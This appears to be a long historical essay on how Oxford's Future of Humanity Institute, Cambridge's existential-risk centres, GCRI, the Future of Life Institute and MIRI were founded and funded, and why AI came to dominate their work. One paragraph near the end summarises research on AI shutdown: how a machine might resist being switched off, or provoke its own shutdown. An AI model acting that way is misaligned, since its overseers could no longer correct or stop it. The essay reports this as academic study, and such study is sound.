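Sandberg also breaks down the institute's funding for 2005 to 2016 as 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares total 100% without the European Union's enhancement project, the Future of Life Institute or the European Research Council, so they can't be a complete account of the institute's income. They seem to cover only the sources he itemises next to them, which add up to a little over £4 million.

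The Amlin project is the clearest case of a funder setting the topic. Insurers around the world used the same few models to estimate losses from catastrophes. If one was wrong, many companies would make the same mistake at once, and the whole industry could fail. In 2015, the researchers developed a way to score this danger. Sandberg considered the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it to another Oxford group.

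The institute's work on AI developed differently. It began before the large grants from funders worried about AI, so those grants can't explain why the institute turned to the subject. Bostrom started his book six years before the Future of Life Institute's grants and eight years before the first large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up under the influence of effective altruism. The first AI conference and the first technical hires also came earlier. The Martin School's second grant could cover AI, but its stated purpose was much wider.

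If anything, the institute's research attracted the money. In explaining its £1.62 million grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) described *Superintelligence* as the institute's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI. It hoped the grant would increase Bostrom's output, but was concerned that much of the institute's most valuable work seemed to depend on him, that he gave junior researchers little guidance, and that the staff had limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology.

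But the order of events doesn't show that money was unimportant before 2015. Sandberg doesn't identify most of the early private donors, some of whom may have given because they were worried about AI. Martin's money also mattered less directly, because its broad terms allowed Bostrom to abandon a survey of existential risks and write a different book. A funder who had paid specifically for the survey might have insisted that he finish it.

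It also does not show that Bostrom and his colleagues chose AI by comparing it with the other dangers on their list. Sandberg mainly describes a comparison with enhancement, and does not report that anyone weighed AI against engineered disease or climate change before the change of direction. His explanation, that the AI problem proved unexpectedly deep, may well be right. But the dates also fit another explanation. Bostrom had been thinking about superintelligence since the 1990s, and an author is likely to find most to say about a subject that already interests him.

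The institute's mission statements do not help to decide between them, because none of the versions Sandberg collected mentions AI or any other specific danger. The wording changed at least seven times on the institute's website. In 2008 the mission was to bring "excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", and by 2017 it was to explore how to ensure "a long flourishing future". In the fullest version, from 2016, the institute said it pursued questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight. These criteria are close to effective altruism's tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Sandberg confirms that the movement influenced how the institute chose its topics.

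### Growth and new teams, 2015 to 2020

The 2018 award from Open Philanthropy greatly increased the institute's funding. A year earlier, the institute had received and spent about £1 million, with most of its income coming from academic grants. *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's page on the award, gives the maximum as £13.4 million over three years, or nearly £4.5 million a year. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reported that £6 million of this was committed up front and called the donation the largest in the philosophy faculty's history.

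Sandberg describes the foundation's support as unrestricted, which is accurate for most of the 2017 grant but less accurate for the 2018 one. The largest parts of the 2018 grant were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance, and some of the money depended on successful hiring. Much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

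The money also widened the institute's work beyond AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had funded Piers Millett's work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The biological team studied how to trace an engineered disease to the laboratory that made it, and how to share research without helping someone build a weapon. A funder strongly concerned about AI thus paid for work on another existential risk, though not on all of them. Sandberg's survey of the institute's research has separate sections on biological risk, AI safety, AI governance and digital minds, but none on nuclear war or climate change.

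The reading list that the Future of Humanity Institute published when it closed has a similar balance, with 17 papers under AI safety and AI governance and 4 under biological risk. Nuclear weapons appear mainly as a source of lessons for AI, in one paper on the failed 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy and another on the building of the first bomb. Former staff chose these papers in 2024, when AI was much more prominent than it had been in 2005, so the list may make the institute look more focused on AI than it was.

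Another 15 papers deal with existential and catastrophic risk in general. This was where the shared list had the most effect on the institute's research, because the staff looked for problems that arise with many different hazards. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, for instance, asked how far anyone should trust a calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The calculation might be wrong, so the total probability has two parts:

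P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in that case is one in ten thousand, then the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one in ten million chance of disaster, a hundred times the physicists' figure. The same reasoning applies to a reassuring calculation about a virus or an AI system.

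Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described another general problem, the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when, for example, any one of ten well-meaning laboratories could do harm by publishing a dangerous discovery. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding more laboratories, even equally careful ones, raises that chance. They proposed that each group defer to the others' judgement or, preferably, that all of them set up institutions to decide together. Their reasoning also applies to a country considering altering the climate on its own.

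In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up the Governance of AI Program. The staff had come to think that a technical solution would not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use it. In an earlier paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race between teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. They found that a winner-takes-all prize may push teams to do so. Dafoe's team studied competition between countries, malicious uses of AI and ways to share its profits. It proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would commit that if they made enormous profits from AI, they would distribute part of them widely. The team became the institute's largest.

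Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell as private funding grew. But their contracts generally lasted two or three years, and the institute offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Sandberg presents this as a way to take chances on unusual candidates, since the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. In 2018 the institute started a training programme for young researchers, because many applicants for ordinary posts seemed too attached to narrow topics.

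### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. Ough reports that the hiring freeze was occasionally lifted for short periods after negotiations. The fundraising ban also had exceptions. Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $3.1 million for the training programme in 2021. The foundation also paid $400,000 towards administration through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university.

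During the pandemic, the institute's researchers helped estimate how well measures such as closing schools had worked against COVID-19. The resulting paper became one of the most cited in the history of *Science*. But when a donor offered to pay for an expanded forecasting project, which needed software engineers from outside the university, the researchers concluded that getting the grant through Oxford's administration would be too difficult, and the expansion did not happen.

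In 2021 the governance team left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme, also resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated little with staff and put his own research before relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Cotton-Barratt had not intended. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size.

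In January 2023 Bostrom published an email that he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and believed to be true, and had used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the sentence. He published the email because he had learned that Émile Torres had found it and was about to do so. In an apology published with it, Bostrom repudiated the email as "disgusting" and blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism, and some of Bostrom's staff disapproved of the apology.

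The university suspended him while it investigated. For seven months he could not contact his colleagues or work on anything connected with the institute. In August 2023 a university representative told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed that his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

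### Why Oxford closed it

The institute's own explanation was "administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. Bostrom spoke of a pressure to conform and "death by bureaucracy". Sandberg describes a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Getting the faculty to release the money took 308 emails. He also complains that the institute could hardly ever make senior appointments outside philosophy.

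The university has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. An article in the student newspaper Cherwell, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, gives a slightly different statement, in which the university called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers. Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said no.

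The institute was already in decline before the email. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier, and the largest team had already left. But the email may have made the institute harder to save. It kept the director away for seven months when the staff most needed someone to negotiate for them, and it damaged the institute's reputation a few months after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which had been about to become a major source of money for longtermist causes. The university's denial comes secondhand from Bostrom, whose account Oxford has not contradicted.

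Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. It also kept its informal structure too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, was harsher, and wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives the example of a SIM card that the staff bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. The university also reacted badly when the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy.

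Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years the institute needed academic grants and wrote the kind of papers the faculty recognised. Private funding, mostly for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, later made it less dependent on that recognition, but the faculty still controlled its contracts and its access to its own money. By then the institute had grown larger than the faculty. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed the freeze to throttle the institute, but the faculty has never published its reasons.

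Hostility to the subject seems unlikely to explain the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on longtermism in the same faculty and published more conventional academic research, outlasted Bostrom's institute. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff and a greater emphasis on classical philosophy.

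## Cambridge and the American institutes: other founders, other lists

Bostrom was interested in superintelligent machines before the Oxford institute existed, so the institute's history alone can't show whether AI came to dominate there because the arguments were strong or because he was in charge. Three other organisations started with similar lists of risks but different founders. A philosopher, an astrophysicist and a software engineer founded the Cambridge centre, two risk analysts founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and a group led by a physicist founded the Future of Life Institute. By 2026 the Cambridge centre's director was a specialist in nuclear weapons, the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was writing mainly about American democracy, and the Future of Life Institute called itself an AI think tank.

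### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from cancer or heart disease. Price knew the argument behind this fear but had never met anyone from the software business who took it so seriously. He also knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who was more worried about biotechnology, and decided that he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists".

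Tallinn brought his case to Cambridge in February 2012, in a lecture organised by the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). By June the three men had formed the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) gives their first list of dangers: AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and possible extreme effects of climate change. The list was close to Joy's from 2000, with climate change added.

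The founders left out asteroids and volcanoes on purpose. Price used "existential risks" more narrowly than Bostrom, for risks that are "our fault". He argued that scientists had already studied natural hazards fairly well and that the hazards were probably smaller than the dangers from new technology. Nuclear weapons were not on the June list either.

The three did not agree about AI. Price had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and his own argument was more modest. He argued that intelligence gives people control over their surroundings, but that it evolved under tight limits, since a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. Engineers may one day build machines that do the same things without those limits, and Price saw no good reason to be confident that people would fare reasonably well after such a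 change. A Cambridge zoologist he met thought this far-fetched and worried more about designer bacteria. Price wrote that many of the scholars he had met thought these dangers important and seriously understudied, but differed strikingly about which was most pressing.

### "Terminator Studies"

The University of Cambridge announced the centre in November 2012, when it had no premises and no long-term funding. It was due to launch in 2013, according to the Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012). In the university's announcement, Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction. He said it would be "an additional danger" if serious researchers avoided real risks for that reason, and that Cambridge could give the subject "the prominence and academic respectability" it deserved.

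Many journalists emphasized science fiction in their coverage of the centre. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described the danger as robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". The Mancunion, a student newspaper in Manchester, reported in *Cambridge to begin ‘Terminator Studies’* that people were already calling the centre the "Terminator Studies" department. The Independent, a national paper, titled its story *Will machines kill mankind?* Some of these articles also briefly mentioned biotechnology and climate change.

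The journalists' emphasis on AI was already present in the University of Cambridge's announcement. It opened with I. J. Good, the mathematician who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, and most of the text was about AI. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change were little more than items in a list. That list ended with "and even artificial intelligence", which suggests that the university expected readers to find AI the strangest item. Three years later, Biba's (2015) profile of Rees, *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, still gave whether robots might take over the Earth as its example of a question for the centre.

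The founders had prestige to set against the jokes. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, and people of similar standing soon agreed to advise the project, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Baum, who was outside the project, said the founders were using their influence and "the Cambridge brand" to attract important people and attention, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's interview notes, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). Bostrom's group had built its standing by publishing papers that other philosophers could judge. The Cambridge centre had famous supporters before it had published anything, which made the subject look respectable but did not show whether the research would be good.

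### How the Cambridge centre broadened

Tallinn's seed donation paid for the first lectures, workshops and fundraising, and the university's humanities research centre hosted the project. Its first manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was on the staff of the Oxford institute and divided his time between the two. An early application for a European grant named Bostrom alongside Price, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta.

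The centre's flagship research programme began in October 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a grant of $2,744,668 over three years, with Price in charge. The foundation gave AI and biotechnology as its two examples of new dangers. It reasoned that new technologies might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and that AI might take that power out of human hands altogether. But the task it funded was general: the researchers would draft a model of how to study and manage such risks, test parts of it, and learn from what failed.

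They used this freedom to study a wide range of subjects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists 29 papers, talks and other works under the programme, and none has artificial intelligence in its title. Two are surveys of new threats to wildlife and ecosystems. Others deal with supervolcanoes, chemical weapons, the resilience of Korean cities to climate change, and the language barriers that keep scientists from using one another's work. AI is missing from the titles partly because other grants paid for that research.

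At least three of the 29 concern "structured expert elicitation", a way of getting usable estimates when data are scarce. In one version, experts research a question and answer it privately, discuss why their answers differ, and answer again. The organisers then combine the second answers. Bonnie Wintle, one of the programme's early researchers, worked on this method and the wildlife surveys. The technique suits any hazard without a track record, and the shared list gave researchers on AI and climate a common tool. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, researchers used it for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an influential report on how criminals and governments could abuse AI, and Dasgupta used it for a workshop on climate ethics at the Vatican.

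The centre's first international conference shows the same breadth. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduced 14 papers, many of them from the conference, for a special issue of the journal *Futures*. Two were about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and one reviewed ways to prevent or weaken a supervolcanic eruption. Another proposed a group in the British Parliament to represent future generations, and its three authors set one up in January 2018. The only passage about AI that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted from the papers was a complaint that speculation about machines overtaking people was "somewhat premature" and drew attention away from the effects of existing systems. They called this an important lesson but denied that attention to one kind of risk had to come at the expense of another.

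In a later progress report, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk named four areas of research: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the Templeton programme's general work on managing extreme technological risk. Rees led the next large project, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, which ran from December 2019 to November 2022. The change of name from "extreme technological risk" reflected a change in subject. The project's examples were pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI, and only the last is a danger from new technology in Price's original sense.

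By 2022 the researchers were studying risks well beyond the founders' list. Their most widely noticed papers that year included *Climate Endgame*, on catastrophic warming, and *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare*, although Price had named volcanoes ten years earlier as an example of what the centre would not study.

### A separate home for AI

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that he and his colleagues had developed the proposal at the existential risk centre but that the new centre would be separate. Price became the new centre's director, and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani became his deputy. It had branches at Oxford,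 led by Bostrom, Imperial College London, led by Murray Shanahan, and Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell.

The existential risk centre had studied AI mainly as a possible catastrophe. The Leverhulme centre would also cover autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the length of the grant mattered as much as its subject, because it would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field. He expected about ten new research posts across the four universities.

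The centre opened in October 2016. By then the Templeton grant was a year old, but Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* still described the existential risk centre as "funded by Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn". The Leverhulme grant was worth about $1.5 million a year at the exchange rate of the time, and the Templeton grant a little over $900,000, although four universities shared the Leverhulme money. AI, which had started as one item on Cambridge's list of risks, now had more secure funding than the programme that covered them all.

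The two centres have been neighbours again since November 2023, as parts of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also includes a third centre that works on "human-inspired" AI.

The existential risk centre has depended partly on support from an American organisation, the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant and reports that the institute's support made it possible to fund a director for five years. The historian Matthew Connelly took the post in July 2023. S. M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, became director in 2025. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* (2026), Amadae warned of a new arms race and introduced a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons. The article presents AI mainly as a danger to nuclear decisions, since leaders with about 15 minutes to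 respond to an attack might defer to systems that tend to escalate.

### Risk analysts on a small budget

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, without a university's backing, after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. The society's members estimate how likely harmful events are and which measures would reduce the damage most.

Baum was most interested in what the GiveWell notes call "crosscutting" research, which covers questions such as which risks deserve more resources. He said in 2013 that few people were working on these questions, and he acknowledged that they were hard. With Barrett and Kelly Hostetler, he had made a detailed estimate of the yearly probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The results ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knew how likely people were to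 act on a false alarm. If researchers could not estimate even the most familiar risk more precisely, ranking it against AI would involve a lot of guesswork.

Some crosscutting questions can be answered without precise probabilities. Keeping nuclear explosives ready to deflect an asteroid would make an impact less likely, but it might also make war more likely, so someone who studied only asteroids could recommend a policy that left people less safe overall. Another of Baum's papers examined what might happen if a war or pandemic interrupted efforts to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The particles would fall out within a few years and temperatures would rise quickly, so the survivors of one catastrophe would face a second. Baum was also interested in measures that would help against many hazards at once, such as larger grain stores.

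The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also studied AI and attracted funding for it. In *GCRI Receives $250,000 Donation For AI Research And Outreach*, Baum announced a gift from Gordon Irlam, most of which would pay Baum and another researcher during 2019. All the funded projects were at least partly about AI, on topics from company governance to military uses. Irlam noted that the institute had so far done its work "on a very small budget", and Baum hoped to raise $1.5 million.

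Some later money had no such conditions. Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* reports $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, both through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the total from that fund at nearly $450,000 by June 2022. The Future of Life Institute gave Cambridge more than twice that in a single grant.

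The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had five core members at its peak, in 2021 and 2022. At the end of 2024 Barrett left for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, and only Baum remained. In the institute's *2024 Annual Report*, Baum wrote that they had considered disbanding. He blamed "a siloed environment" in which people preferred work on specific risks, but he took full responsibility for the institute's size and said it could have done much differently. Irlam's gift fits Baum's complaint about silos. The unrestricted grants from Tallinn and McCaleb show that some donors would fund the broader agenda, but too few to keep a team together.

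Baum has since moved towards politics. His personal website lists 16 items from 2024 to 2026, of which seven are about democracy, four about AI, three about war, one about armed forces and one about outer space (Baum, 2026). He now thinks that experts who advise officials directly, as he did for most of his career, exclude ordinary citizens and leave nobody to push back when a government ignores the advice. He cites the 1980s movement for nuclear arms control as an example of a better approach. He thinks language models are unlikely to take over the world soon, but he calls the remaining uncertainty worrying.

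### From a general mission to AI

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Tallinn, who had now co-founded one organisation on each side of the Atlantic.

The Future of Life Institute began with a broad mission. In *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the institute and quoted its mission of "safeguarding life" and helping humanity steer its course through "new technologies and challenges". The statement did not mention AI. At the launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, Tallinn shared the platform with two geneticists, a physicist and a researcher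 on digital business. One of the geneticists, George Church, also advised the centre. The Future of Life Institute (2014) billed Tallinn as a philanthropist supporting research on existential risk in general.

Within eight months, the Future of Life Institute had made AI its main subject. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico where people building AI systems met economists, lawyers and ethicists. They identified research that could make AI more beneficial and avoid its pitfalls, and described it in an open letter. Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants that month. The institute's *Our history* calls the resulting programme the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for research on safe and beneficial AI.

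Besides funding the Oxford institute, the grant programme paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the Leverhulme centre would build on the meeting's "Puerto Rico Agenda", and credited Musk with having "helped massively boost this field".

In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. Participants adopted 23 principles on AI research, ethics and longer-term issues. One was that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. By choosing this venue, the institute presented AI as a field like biotechnology, in which researchers could agree on rules early.

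The institute had many donors, but most of its money came from a few. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists 1,500 donations up to December 2022, as well as $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Musk paid for the first grants, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had more than 35 full-time staff and described itself as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". "Oldest" is doubtful, since Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, but the description shows that the institute now considers AI its subject. Its work still covers other hazards, though often through their connection with AI. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the end of an 18-month project with the institute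 on how AI might affect biosecurity, cybersecurity and other global risks.

### How much the founders mattered

The last column of the table is a rough judgement from each organisation's recent work and its description of itself.

| Organisation | Founders' disciplines | Main funders | First list of risks | Share of work on AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Philosophy, astrophysics, software | Tallinn, Templeton World Charity Foundation, Future of Life Institute | AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change | One area among several; the director works on nuclear weapons |
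| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Philosophy, machine learning | Leverhulme Trust | AI only | All |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Risk analysis, environmental ethics | Irlam, Tallinn, McCaleb | No fixed list; in 2013 Baum discussed nuclear war, environmental damage, new technologies and asteroids | About a quarter of the director's recent work |
| Future of Life Institute | Physics, software, AI research, psychology | Musk, Buterin, Open Philanthropy, many small donors | New technologies, especially AI and biotechnology | Most |

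These organisations are connected. Tallinn founded two of them and gave money to a third. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Oxford before and while he built up the Cambridge centre, Bostrom led the Leverhulme centre's Oxford branch, and Baum sits on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Their members had read the same books and talked to one another, so the similar first lists don't show that several groups separately concluded that AI belonged with biotechnology.

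The differences are more informative, because shared people and money can't easily explain them. The best test is Tallinn, who was more worried about AI than his fellow founders in Cambridge and paid for the centre's first activities. If one founder's fears and money were enough to set an agenda, the centre should have come to resemble the Future of Life Institute. Instead, its staff studied volcanoes, wildlife and nuclear weapons. Tallinn shared influence there with Rees, with Dasgupta, who chaired the management board, and with a charity that funded the study of a whole class of risks. The university's many academics also had their own subjects, and its conservation scientists were especially active in the centre's early work. The Future of Life Institute had no faculty around it and could reorganise its work around AI in less than a year, when a successful meeting coincided with a large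 gift.

But Cambridge is a weaker counterexample than it first seems, because some of its AI research moved to a separate organisation, the Leverhulme centre. Price, who had come to existential risk through AI, became its director while also running the broader Templeton programme. If the two centres are counted as one Cambridge project, AI had the larger and longer grant. The founders' interest in AI had lasting effects at Cambridge, but mostly at the Leverhulme centre, and this left the original centre freer to study other things.

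Founders probably had the most influence at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum and Barrett wanted to study the risks as a group, and Baum still did so 15 years later, even after accepting money for AI. The institute had no faculty, board of famous professors or major donor that could redirect him, but this also meant it had little to fall back on when Barrett left.

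## The case that the shared list sheltered research on AI

Sandberg compares the Oxford institute to a greenhouse. Its staff looked for neglected topics that deserved research, showed that progress was possible, set directions for the work and attracted bright people to it. Once a topic was established, they let it go and turned to "the next seedlings". AI governance fits this pattern best, though the AI governance team left mainly to escape the faculty's restrictions.

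Sandberg's greenhouse was the institute itself, with its flexible money and its tolerance for odd ideas. Nobody seems to have set out in full the wider argument, that the list of risks protected AI research in the same way, but Price, Sandberg and others have stated parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. In the 2000s, most academics who had heard that AI might end humanity thought the idea was silly, and anyone who studied it risked their reputation.
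2. Nobody laughed at pandemics or nuclear war. A university could therefore host research on catastrophes in general, with AI as one of them.
3. This research brought salaried posts, students, conferences and contact with policymakers, and people used these to work on AI.
4. By the mid-2010s, the subject had enough results and supporters to stand alone.

Price had something like this in mind when he helped start the Cambridge centre. In remarks that Gizmodo repeated, he admitted that people tended to regard clever technology as a "flakey concern".

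### How much ridicule there was

There is good evidence of the mockery. In 2003 even Rees, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre, placed Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" for their predictions about superhuman machines. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone add that Rees compared the pair's belief to the Christian idea of the Rapture. The three think his scepticism was reasonable, because nobody yet had the theory or data to support such grand claims. Sandberg recalls that many of the Oxford institute's topics, not only AI, once met with "sneers of derision".

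David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning, saw the same reaction among AI researchers. In 2013 he joined the University of Montreal, then a leading centre for deep learning, the neural network method that most current AI relies on. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that fellow students looked at him as if he were crazy when he told them over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth". Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that human extinction was a "taboo" topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

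But Krueger also found that most of his colleagues had not thought about the question. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he explains that several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and were working on narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars.

His dates fit poorly with the shelter argument. He got this reaction five years after the Oxford conference and eight years after Bostrom's institute opened. By then, any respect the subject had gained among philosophers had not spread to the people building AI.

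### A list or a university?

The 2008 conference is the best evidence that grouping AI with other risks helped AI research enter academia. Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself and had no academic standing, spoke there, and Oxford University Press published his chapter in a book that also covered asteroids and pandemics. Ough sees his later work with Bostrom as the symbolic entry of his ideas into academia. However, their chapter on the ethics of AI appeared in a Cambridge handbook about AI that didn't cover other catastrophes.

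Bostrom credited Oxford with protecting the institute. In a 2018 poem, he wrote that its "unusual proclivities" were "shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wore mortar boards. That protection was incomplete, since an academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" the institute.

Bostrom's institute was part of a university and also grouped AI with other risks, so its history can't show which of the two protected its research on AI. Organisations with only one of these, or neither, are better evidence.

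| Organisation and opening year | In a university? | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Yes | Several risks | Grew to about 40 staff; closed in 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2011 | No | Several risks | Never had more than five core members |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 | Yes | AI only | Began with £10 million over ten years |
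| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2000 | No | AI only | Found donors and recruits, but little academic standing |

The comparison suggests that a university helped more than the shared list did. But staff at Cambridge's existential risk centre wrote the proposal for the Leverhulme centre, so defenders of the list can fairly count that centre among its successes. It is harder for them to claim the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, because Stuart Russell, who founded it in 2016, had co-written the standard textbook on AI and did not need AI to be grouped with other catastrophic risks for people to listen to him.

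### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Russell's centre opened late, when AI was already advancing quickly. A comparison from the earlier years is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden and colleagues, it first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the problems such a machine would pose. One of Yudkowsky's early proposals was to give the machine the wishes people would agree on if they knew more and thought faster.

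The institute raised money without a university affiliation or a shared list of risks. *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of early AI safety work, which had close ties to transhumanism. The institute later dropped "Singularity" from its name, sold the brand, and grew considerably.

It also produced technical research. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky, Oxford's Stuart Armstrong and another colleague examined how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. The machine has a reason to resist if its designers assign too little value to shutdown, and a reason to behave so badly that people press the switch if they assign too much. Making it indifferent to shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, because it may then take large risks and force its own shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

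Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays, and even his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Russell took the institute seriously enough to list it on his website beside the Oxford and Cambridge centres and the Future of Life Institute, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. But Krueger told Transformer that most academics dismissed the whole community as "very fringe" until quite recently.

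AI safety could therefore get money, recruits and research ideas without a shared list. The comparison is less clear for academic standing, because the two sides overlapped. Yudkowsky wrote for Bostrom's book, Armstrong worked on the off-switch paper, and Tallinn gave money to both sides. Some of the institute's later reputation may have come from its friends at Oxford, who had borrowed some of their ideas from Yudkowsky.

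### What persuaded AI researchers

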